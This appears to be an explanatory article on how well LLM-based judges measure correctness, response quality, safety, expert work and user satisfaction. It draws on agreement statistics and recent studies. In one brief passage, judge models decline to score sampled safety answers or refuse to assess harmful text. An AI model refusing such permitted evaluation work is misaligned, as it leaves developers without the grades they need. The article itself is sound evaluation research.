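# What model-based evaluators can and cannot measure: checkable tasks, user experience and real-world use

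## What is a model-based evaluator, and what can it be asked to measure?

A model-based evaluator, or judge, is an AI model that takes another AI system's output and returns a score, a label or a preference. The judge is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use judges to compare versions of a product before release, to flag unsafe replies and to review more conversations than people could read. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls LLM-as-a-judge the dominant way of evaluating language models.

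A judge will answer almost any question that fits into a prompt, including questions that the text it is given cannot settle. The usefulness of its answers therefore depends heavily on what a developer asks it to measure.

### Three kinds of grader

An AI agent is a system that acts through software tools as well as writing replies. The developer of an agent that handles refunds for an online shop can grade it with a programmatic check, a judge or human graders.

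A programmatic check is a test that ordinary code runs, such as a unit test, an exact match against an expected string, or a comparison of database states. It costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but it checks only for what its programmer anticipated. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives two examples of this limitation. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in reproducing research results, partly because the grading code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the test and a less restrictive set-up around the model. In a simulated flight booking, the same model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, and the test counted this as a failure.

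A judge can handle free text and criteria such as clarity or tone. It may give different verdicts on the same input, and it needs calibration against people. It also costs more than code, but the cost is still small. The 21 judge models that Norman and colleagues tested in spring 2026 had list prices between $0.15 and $5.00 per million input tokens (word fragments), so reading a conversation of 2,000 tokens costs at most one cent. Human raters cost at least a hundred times as much. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues paid theirs $1 per question in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

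People evaluate slowly and disagree with one another, but developers calibrate model judges against their judgments. These people may be raters, who follow instructions to grade conversations that others had, or users, who had the conversations themselves because they wanted something from them. Anthropic advises developers to use code where they can, model judges where code won't work, and human graders sparingly, to check the other two.

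### One judge call

The developer's program assembles a prompt from an instruction, a rubric (a written list of criteria) and a transcript (the full record of the conversation, including the agent's tool use). It sends the prompt to the judge model and extracts the verdict from the reply. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for grading a single answer instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must first write a short explanation, then give a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets so that a program can find it.

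Anthropic's sample rubric for the refund agent is more specific, with three statements: the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, it explained the resolution clearly, and it based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The guide recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it has too little information.

A developer can check the evaluator's explanation, but the explanation does not prove that the verdict is based on sound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to work out how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10 and then grade two answers to the problem. GPT-4 repeated the faulty working in one answer, got 20 and marked that answer correct, although it found the right number, 19, when given the problem alone.

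A model-based evaluator, or judge, can give its verdict in several formats. It can score each reply on a scale, which works for any number of systems, but the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model. It can also give a yes/no label, which forces a decision. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's review of about two dozen papers, recommends yes/no labels where possible, because a developer can then count how many of the bad replies the judge caught. In a pairwise choice, the judge compares two replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. The review recommends pairwise choices for matters of taste such as tone, and judging one reply at a time for questions such as whether it is faithful to a source document.

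Pairwise judgments can depend on the order in which the answers are shown. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They therefore counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

Each format can be used with or without a reference answer. In a small test, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 judgments under the plain prompt, in 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt contained a solution it had worked out separately.

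Grading against a reference answer still requires judgement. Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, gave judges a question, an expected answer and a chatbot's answer. The judges returned a label (true, false or not given) and, in the most elaborate version, a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation. One question was about the coins in a treasure. The expected answer specified 2,584 silver coins minted between 1066 and 1068, but the chatbot said only that the treasure included silver coins. The judge's confidence was 0.7 on the metal but 0.5 and 0.3 on the missing details. The human annotators also disagreed about this case.

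### A ladder of targets

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. The agent apologises, looks up the policy, refunds $40 and closes the ticket. The customer's last message is "ok". A developer could ask at least five questions about this conversation, and the evidence for answering them is in different places.

| Question | What settles it | Can a judge read it off the transcript? |
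|---|---|---|
| Did the agent enter the refund correctly? | The shop's payment database | Not from the agent's words; code can compare the record with the order |
| Was the answer accurate and polite? | The transcript, read beside the refund policy | Yes, though readers may differ over politeness |
| Was it safe? | The transcript and tool log, read beside the safety rules | Mostly, for example whether the agent verified the customer's identity |
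| Was this customer satisfied? | The customer | No, there are only hints |
| Did the customer's problem go away? | Events after the conversation | No |

At the most basic level, an agent's message that a refund has gone through is weak evidence that it has. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves the database in. A programmatic check verifies that outcome better than a judge does. A judge is well suited to assessing accuracy, politeness and safety. To assess these, a careful human reader would need the same material as the judge, which is the text and the rules that apply to it.

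A transcript can't establish whether a customer was satisfied. The "ok" could come from a relieved customer or from one who has given up on the shop, and if the transcripts are identical, neither a human nor a machine can tell which from the text alone. A judge can still estimate which is more likely, and the estimate may well be better than chance. A thumbs-down would help, but Anthropic describes such feedback as sparse and self-selected.

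Whether the customer's problem was solved depends on what happens after the reply. The bank may return the refund because the card has expired, or the customer may have needed a working kettle by Saturday more than the $40. Developers can find out by following up with customers or by running an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares results such as retention or task completion. Either method takes days or weeks. A pleasant experience and a solved problem also don't always go together, since a curt reply may fix the problem and a gracious one may not.

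### How developers test a judge

To test a judge, a developer has people label a sample of outputs, runs the judge on the same sample and compares the two sets of labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases where the labels match. It misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people mark 90 of 100 conversations as satisfactory and 10 as unsatisfactory. A judge that approves everything agrees with them in 90 cases. A judge that flags ten conversations, five of them correctly, finds half of the unsatisfactory ones, yet it also agrees in 90 cases (85 satisfactory and 5 unsatisfactory).

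Cohen's kappa (κ) separates these two judges. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that flags ten conversations and the people it is compared with both use "satisfactory" 90% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For the judge that approves everything, chance agreement is 0.90, the same as its actual agreement, so κ is 0. A perfect judge would score 1. Studies also report κ well below raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and κ of 0.59. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two automated classifiers agreed on 82.3% of one group of cases, but κ was only 0.35.

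Class-wise accuracy is the share of correct verdicts within each label. The judge that flags ten conversations is right on 94% of the satisfactory ones and 50% of the unsatisfactory ones. Its false-alarm rate, the share of satisfactory conversations it wrongly flags, is about 6%. Correlation applies to scores on a scale. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with people's, so a judge that always scores two points higher than people do still has a correlation of 1.

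Kappa has its critics. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper led by researchers at Meta, recommend the average of the class-wise accuracies instead. In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 replies violate a policy. A sensitive judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly passes 85% of the acceptable replies, while a cautious judge catches 57% and passes 92%. The cautious judge has the higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, and their counts also give it the higher kappa, about 0.42 against 0.38. Yet the sensitive judge is better at telling two AI models apart. If a share x of a model's replies are violations, a judge will report

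y = hit rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

so any true difference between two models shrinks by the factor (hit rate − false-alarm rate). That factor is 0.61 for the sensitive judge and 0.49 for the cautious one, and a true gap of ten points shows up as about six points or five. The formula is less kind to the sensitive judge on absolute levels. With a true violation rate of 8.3%, it would report about 20%, and the cautious judge about 12%. The choice depends on whether the developer wants a ranking or a rate.

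When nearly every case has the same label, a single case can change kappa greatly. If people and the judge each flag one of 100 conversations, kappa is 1 if they flag the same one and about 0 if they don't, while raw agreement only drops from 100% to 98%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa for its deliberately skewed samples.

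### The 2023 result and its raters

A study by Zheng and colleagues made judges popular. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 human raters then compared the answers in pairs. Where both named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a rater in 85% of cases, and two raters agreed with each other in 81%. The often-repeated claim of over 80% agreement with human preferences comes from this result. With ties included, first-turn agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a rater and 63% between two raters, compared with 33% for random choice.

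If that 33% is the agreement expected by chance, 66% agreement gives a κ of about 0.49. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 newer judges on MT-Bench and warn that 85% raw agreement there corresponds to a κ of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to correcting for chance, but ties probably explain much of it. Their raw figure leaves out ties, and 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a κ of 0.70.

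Agreement between GPT-4 and the raters also varied widely around the average, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant.

The raters, mostly graduate students, came from more than ten universities. They graded answers to questions the researchers had written, following an on-screen instruction much like the judge's prompt. One question asked for a travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, which none of the raters needed. The 85% therefore measures agreement between the judge and the raters when both read the same text and applied the same criteria.

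Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors' votes 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. These visitors were closer to being users, since they chose the question. Their votes record which reply they liked better on reading it. Zheng and colleagues treat human preferences as "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility", but such votes can't show that much, because a user can prefer one of two replies and be satisfied with neither.

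## How well do they judge correctness, response quality and safety?

A vote for one reply over another doesn't show whether either is correct. Judges have the most information to work with when they assess correctness, because they can often compare an answer with a fixed reference.

### Correctness

Without a reference answer, a judge has to solve the task itself, which may be as hard for it as for the model being tested. GPT-4's mistakes on the ten mathematics questions are a small example of this.

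*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined this on a larger scale. People labelled 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, including answers to new business and finance questions. Judges graded better on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Correct references written by people made up for much of a weaker judge's lack of ability. With them, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, agreed with the human labels more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-generated references. A developer with a fixed set of test questions may therefore gain more by paying people to write good references than by switching to a stronger judge. This does not help with live conversations, where users ask questions for which nobody has prepared an answer.

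For open-ended questions, a list of specific criteria can replace a reference answer. OpenAI's health benchmark HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each, for example that the reply should tell the user to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1 only has to decide whether a reply meets each criterion, because the physicians did most of the medical thinking when they wrote the criteria. A program then adds up the points.

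OpenAI compared the grader's decisions with those of physicians and reported a macro F1 of about 0.71. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the judge finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A judge with perfect precision that finds only one in ten of the true cases has an F1 of 0.18. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "criterion met" and "criterion not met", so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. The grader's macro F1 of 0.71 is well below 1, but physicians also disagreed about many of these criteria, and the grader did about as well as a typical physician.

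The tasks in OpenAI's GDPval (2025) come from 44 occupations and ask for the kind of document a professional would deliver, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Experts in each occupation compared pairs of deliverables and chose the better one. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The grader therefore came close to human performance on this work, even though it disagreed with the experts in about a third of cases.

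### Response quality

Qualities such as fluency and relevance have no reference answer. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Westminster City Council, a local authority in London, tested a judge on these qualities before relying on it. The judge assessed a chatbot that answers questions from the council's public website. The chatbot had not yet gone live, so the conversations came from internal testing.

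Two people and OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano, acting as the judge, graded the same 118 conversations on seven dimensions. They scored fluency, relevance, toxicity and conciseness from 1 to 3. They also answered three yes/no questions: whether the chatbot's messages contained harmful content, whether the user's messages did, and whether the chatbot refused the request.

The council's team then tested whether the human graders and the judge graded differently. On six dimensions, they found evidence that they did not. The data were between 4 and 14 times as likely if people and the judge graded alike as if they differed. The exception was conciseness, where the judge's odds of giving a higher rating were about one-sixth of the human graders' odds because it favoured the middle of the scale, though it also tended to avoid the lowest mark.

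This kind of test detects a judge that is harsher or more lenient than people, but it doesn't establish that the judge gives the same conversations the same grades. If people mark ten conversations as irrelevant and the judge marks ten different ones, the two sets of grades have the same distribution and the judge passes. That may be enough for the council, which wants to track average quality, and the team went on to run the judge on all 865 conversations. But a developer who wants a list of bad replies to fix needs a judge that agrees with people on individual replies.

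The human grades were also an imperfect standard. The two graders agreed almost perfectly on toxicity, relevance, refusals and unsafe user messages, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement related to kappa) of at least 0.97. They agreed less on fluency (0.72), conciseness and the safety of the chatbot's messages (both about 0.65). The judge's one clear bias was on a dimension where the graders also had trouble agreeing.

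Judging is harder when quality depends on inferring what a speaker meant but didn't say outright. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave five models 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Each model wrote one sentence per excerpt about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences through an Amazon evaluation service, and trained people rated a sample of 60, with three raters for each.

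When averaged by model, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.60, which could easily be chance with only five models (p = 0.28). Both put Command R+ and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last two places, though in opposite order, and they disagreed about which model was best. Gemini's responses often stopped mid-sentence, a fault that takes little interpretation to detect. Han and colleagues conclude that judges are better at eliminating weak models than at choosing among good ones, and these results are consistent with that but only weak evidence for it.

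In two individual cases, the judge and human raters disagreed sharply. One interviewer exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2.00, objecting that it added information the speaker had not explicitly stated. In the other case, a teacher answered a question with little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this full marks, while human raters gave it 2.22.

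Part of this disagreement comes from the instructions. The judge scored "faithfulness", which Amazon defines as staying grounded in the provided context, while the human raters used a rubric that rewarded attention to implied meaning. A judge that penalises inference is applying Amazon's definition rather strictly. The full marks for the "extensive experience" sentence are harder to explain by the instructions, because that sentence should fail on faithfulness too. On a third criterion, coherence, the judge gave the top score to 59 of the 60 sampled sentences, so the score could not separate good interpretations from poor ones.

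### Safety: obvious harm

Judging safety often means deciding whether a reply contains forbidden content, and judges do this well when that content is plainly there. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 chat models as judges on 534 items. On 416 items, the judge had to detect undesired content, including encouragement of self-harm, instructions for crime, personal data, phishing text and successful jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards). On the other 118, it had to judge correctness by deciding whether two statements meant the same or whether an answer was true according to a reference. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt asking it to reason step by step, reached an F1 of 0.96.

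One person labelled all the items, so the figure measures agreement with that person. The items were also fairly simple, mostly single exchanges in English with a yes/no verdict.

A judge's F1 score also depends on how common harmful replies are in the test. Biskupski and Kleber used roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable items, whereas harmful replies are rare in most products. A judge that catches 96% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced test. If the same judge reads 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, it will flag 96 harmful replies and 396 harmless ones. Its precision drops to about 20% and its F1 to 0.32. It may still be useful, since a person can read 492 flagged replies more easily than 10,000, but a developer who blocked every flagged reply would mostly block harmless ones.

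*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses newer judges on more serious risks. Its system tests 18 AI models with items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If a benchmark has a reference answer or a fixed scoring rule, the system uses that. Otherwise two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, independently grade each reply against the benchmark's criteria. To test the judges, two people graded a random sample of replies without seeing the judges' scores. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with the number of replies in brackets.

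| Risk | GPT judge and people | Claude judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.84 (15) | 1.00 (5) | 0.84 (15) |
| Cyber-attacks | 0.89 (25) | 0.84 (25) | 0.78 (25) |
| Loss of human control over AI | 1.00 (5) | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 (5) |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.66 (50) | 0.71 (49) | 0.79 (50) |
| All | 0.78 (95) | 0.79 (83) | 0.82 (95) |

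Overall, the judges agreed with people nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other. The samples are too small to support much more than that, and the perfect scores are based on only four or five answers each. Manipulation has the largest sample and the weakest agreement between judges and people, and it is also the hardest risk to define. A human auditor checked automatically rewritten test items and found that 67% of the manipulation items kept the original harm, compared with 92% of the cyber-attack items.

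On manipulation, the two judges agreed with each other more than with people. Their kappa with each other was 0.84 over the 6,605 replies that both had graded. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it is a reason for caution about using a second model to confirm the first one's verdict, since both can misread a reply in the same way.

A judge may also refuse to grade safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to score 12 of the sampled answers, and the counts in the table show that ten of these were among the 15 in the weapons category. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop three of OpenAI's reasoning models because content filters blocked the inputs, and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to assess harmful text in their study. Missing scores can distort an average if they fall on the most dangerous material. A developer should count them and have people grade those cases.

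### Safety: bad advice

Harmful advice rarely contains obviously harmful wording. For example, whether a confident estimate of someone's credit score is safe depends on what the model could know, what warnings it gave and what the reader will do with it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares judges on this kind of reply and on overt harm. Six models judged GPT-4o mini's replies to 300 requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. They also judged its replies to 56 requests that involved violence, crime, self-harm or political misuse.

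The six judges' agreement on whether a reply was safe had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 for the overtly harmful requests in English. For advice and decisions it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. The contrast is much smaller in raw agreement, which was 92% in the first group and 74% in the second. The judges agreed more on whether the model had refused a violent request, with an alpha of 0.90, since a refusal is easy to see in the text.

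The study has no human labels, so it can measure how much the judges agree but not which of them are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges passed most of it. When one judge out of six dissents, 5 of the 15 possible pairs disagree, so Haiku alone could account for most of the 26% disagreement. Haiku may have interpreted the replies as accurately as the others but applied a different safety policy. The prompt did not specify which policy to use.

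A clearer rule could settle this sort of dispute, but it would not remove every inconsistency. The researchers translated the English replies into five languages and had the judges assess them again. On advice, Haiku's safety verdicts matched across languages in 80% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 87%. In one case, Gemini rated a reply safe in English but rated the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked a warning, which the English version also lacked. After reading a sample of Gemini's verdicts, the researchers concluded that it was better at identifying appropriate content than omissions.

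A judge can also be consistent without being useful. GPT-4o mini judged advice replies it had written itself and gave them all the same safety verdict in every language, so a developer couldn't use the verdicts to tell which replies were dangerous.

### When the grader needs to be an expert

Medical and legal answers are also hard to judge because a reader without training may not notice a mistake. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an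 expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field.

People without professional training agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. This helps interpret the MT-Bench result, because most of its raters were graduate students and few of its questions required professional expertise. A judge can match ordinary readers' preferences and still miss problems that would concern a specialist.

In the experts' written explanations, one dietitian objected to a reply that did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet, and one psychologist called a reply harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for being detailed. The experts wanted enough detail for the patient but sometimes preferred the shorter answer, because too much information could confuse or frighten people.

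The smaller gap in GDPval suggests that graders newer than GPT-4 do better on professional work, but progress has been uneven. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, found a much larger failure in law. They had three AI models take the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate reads the facts of a case and drafts a judgment. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the three judgments. GPT-4o was given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

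| Criterion (maximum marks) | Committee: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Bielik | GPT-4o: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Bielik |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Flow of the reasoning (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
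| Total (100) | 37, 30, 8 | 88, 90, 85 |

The committee scored all three scripts below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. GPT-4o also gave the three similar scores. The committee regarded the script by Bielik, a Polish model, as a rough outline, and its judgment was dated before the appeal it was supposed to decide. GPT-4o scored it only five points below the best script, while the committee scored it 29 points below.

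The judge scored GPT-4.1's script 51 points higher than the committee did, and 50 of those points came from the marks for legal provisions and facts. The judge and the committee gave similar marks for language and style to the two stronger scripts, which sounded right. Committee members said that GPT-4.1's draft had at first seemed to them, too, to be a valid legal document, but on closer reading they found that it had misidentified the legal issue and relied on case law that didn't apply. Claude's script cited articles that do not exist.

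So a correct reference is not always enough. In arithmetic the judge only has to compare two numbers, but here it had to follow several pages of argument, detect that a real article did not fit the facts, and identify what was missing. The rubric gave little help because it covered only in general terms whether the script used existing, necessary and applicable law. Criteria written like HealthBench's, naming the specific provisions a good answer must apply, might have produced lower and more accurate marks, but Karp and colleagues did not test this. Their result comes from three scripts and one judge model, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but can't be used to estimate how often judges fail in law.

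### What helps a judge

Before the exam, the same Polish team had models extract facts from 101 earlier cases, such as when the contract notice appeared, whether a representative had filed the appeal and how large a fee the appellant had paid. Ordinary code then calculated whether the appeal had arrived in time. GPT-4.1 answered the yes/no questions correctly 98.6% of the time on average. This task tested reading comprehension, not the ability to grade an argument, but a developer can often turn part of a grading task into similar questions. "Does the reply state the deadline?" is easier to answer reliably than "Is the legal analysis sound?", and an expert can write the questions once for use on many replies.

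The wording of the criterion matters most where reasonable graders could apply different policies. A rubric for financial advice should specify whether an AI system may estimate a credit score and, if so, what warning it must give. The warning should be a separate item in the rubric, because judges tend to overlook omissions. None of the studies above measures how much these changes would improve agreement on advice, so a developer would have to test them.

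The model has to be capable enough for the task, but size is only a rough guide. Biskupski and Kleber screened 37 models and excluded seven that could not return a verdict in a format a program could read. Among the rest, models with at least 32 billion parameters generally did best and benefited from prompts with more guidance. Most smaller ones did as well or better with simple instructions, although Qwen2.5 14B was a strong exception. Models trained specifically to filter unsafe content were disappointing outside their own categories. Across the six sets of undesired content, they did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model of similar size to most of them, though one, Granite 3 Guardian, beat it on four of the six.

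Biskupski and Kleber gave six judge models a second prompt asking each to review its own first decision and correct any errors. Nearly all combinations of model and prompt did worse with this step, and the smaller models declined most. Getting the same verdict on repeated runs is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate. At the lowest randomness setting, the twelve best judges gave the same verdict in at least 95.5% of comparisons over five runs, and the small model Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than the more accurate GPT-4o.

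A judge is therefore most likely to grade well when it has the evidence, the criterion names something it can find in that evidence, and it can either recognise the right answer by itself or use a good reference. Even then, a developer needs to compare its grades with those of qualified people on the particular dimension it will grade. The Westminster team would have missed the problem with conciseness if it had looked only at an overall score.

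### When the test itself is wrong

Checking results with code avoids confusing good style with correctness, but the tests can reject correct answers, as the CORE-Bench code did. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in a real software project, and unit tests decide whether it has succeeded. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of these tasks that models had often failed. It found flawed tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, which is at least 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, also found such tests.

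A test can reject a correct solution by requiring a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. This affects the top of a ranking most, because a strong model may solve these tasks and receive no credit, while a weak one would fail them anyway. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that reproduces the official repair from its training data can pass a flawed test that would reject a different but equally good repair.

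Loosening a test has a drawback too, because wrong answers can pass. When Karp and colleagues checked which companies had joined each side of a dispute, an exact comparison counted small differences in a company's name as errors, so they replaced it with a count of the companies on each side. A variant spelling now passes, but so does a list with the right number of wrong names. A judge could compare the names more sensibly than either check, and with the correct list to refer to, it could easily decide whether a variant spelling matches.

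Developers can check a code-based grader by having a model judge or a person read a sample of the answers it rejected. The sample should also include some accepted answers, because an answer can pass every test and still be code that the software's maintainers would not want.

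## Can an evaluator tell whether a user was satisfied?

Testing whether a judge can recognise satisfaction requires knowing what the users themselves thought. Asking outsiders to read the transcripts is easier, and judges agree well with outsiders. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators rated satisfaction in 150 transcripts of AI agents doing service tasks. Scores from two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the annotators' scores, and the annotators' correlation with one another was also 0.85. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked paid annotators which of two dialogues the user would have found more satisfying. On average, two judges agreed with an annotator 59% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 47% of the time.

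But an outsider and a judge read the same text, so they can agree with each other and both be wrong about whether the user was satisfied. Two large studies from 2026 compare judges' ratings with users' reactions, one at a Chinese AI assistant and one at a Turkish online shop.

### Turning behaviour into labels

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, uses logs from a popular Chinese assistant whose users had agreed to share their conversations. Users rarely pressed the assistant's like and dislike buttons, and a sample of 40,000 sessions contained only 65 dislikes. The researchers therefore also used five kinds of behaviour that suggest dissatisfaction.

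| Signal | What the user did | Count in 40,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sent nearly the same question again | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | Asked the question again in other words | 4,773 |
| Skim | Moved on too quickly to have read the reply | 756 |
| Complain | Objected to the reply | 199 |
| Dismiss | Brushed the reply aside | 187 |
| Dislike | Pressed the dislike button | 65 |

A program finds these signals with simple rules, and a language model then checks the matches. The program detects complaints and dismissals by looking for fixed patterns of words, and repeats and rephrasings by measuring how much the new message overlaps with the previous one. It counts a reply as skimmed if the user's next message arrives within 30 seconds and within 0.15 seconds per character of the reply, which is 15 seconds for a 100-character reply.

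A dislike is fairly clear evidence of dissatisfaction, but the other signals are less clear. Repeats and rephrasings make up 93% of the signals in the table. A user may ask again because the first answer failed, or because they liked a poem and want another.

The researchers then used models to select the bad cases. One model proposed candidates, and another scored each from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how severe the failure was and how faithfully the signal reflected it. A candidate needed an average of at least 4 and no score below 3. After a model and human experts checked the cases further, the judging task had 1,000 good cases and 1,000 bad ones. The judge reads the conversation up to the assistant's reply, without seeing what the user did next, and predicts whether the user was satisfied.

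### Judges that approve too much

Hong and colleagues tested 26 models that had no special training for the task. All 26 identified good cases more reliably than bad ones. The table shows seven of the models.

| Judge | All cases correct | Good cases correct | Bad cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2% | 92.7% | 55.7% |
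| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% | 91.6% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.5% | 97.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 96.8% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |

Half of the cases are good, so a judge that always answered "satisfied" would score 50%. DeepSeek V3 comes close to doing that, catching only 116 of the 1,000 bad cases. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 26 judges, caught 615. Cohen's kappa is about 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.11 for DeepSeek V3.

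Newer models often catch more of the bad cases. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 36.7%, version 4.6 caught 51.5% and version 4.7 caught 61.5%, but GPT-5.5 caught fewer than GPT-5.2. Extra reasoning also helps, since Claude Opus 4.7 caught only 50.3% on a low reasoning setting. The researchers also got modest gains by having the judge first infer what kind of person the user was, and by training their own judge on user feedback.

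People found the task hard too. Three experts with at least three years' experience in customer service each judged 50 cases and got 66%, 68% and 74% right. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well overall as a professional reading the same conversation. The experts caught 72% to 76% of the bad cases, more than any of the 26 models, but wrongly flagged more of the good ones. Each expert saw only 25 bad cases, so one case changes the share caught by four percentage points.

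### Neutral answers, scales and rubrics

Hong and colleagues tried three alternatives to a forced choice between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", which may seem too crude to capture people's varied reactions. None of them brought the judges' ratings closer to the users' own.

When judges could also answer "neutral", accuracy fell because they used it for many of the difficult bad cases. The Claude models called 38.5% of the bad cases neutral. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because every case is labeled good or bad and "neutral" always counts as wrong. But the neutral answers also mean that the judges considered many of the replies that annoyed users unremarkable. A developer could still have people review the neutral cases, which would be worthwhile if judges use "neutral" much less often for good replies.

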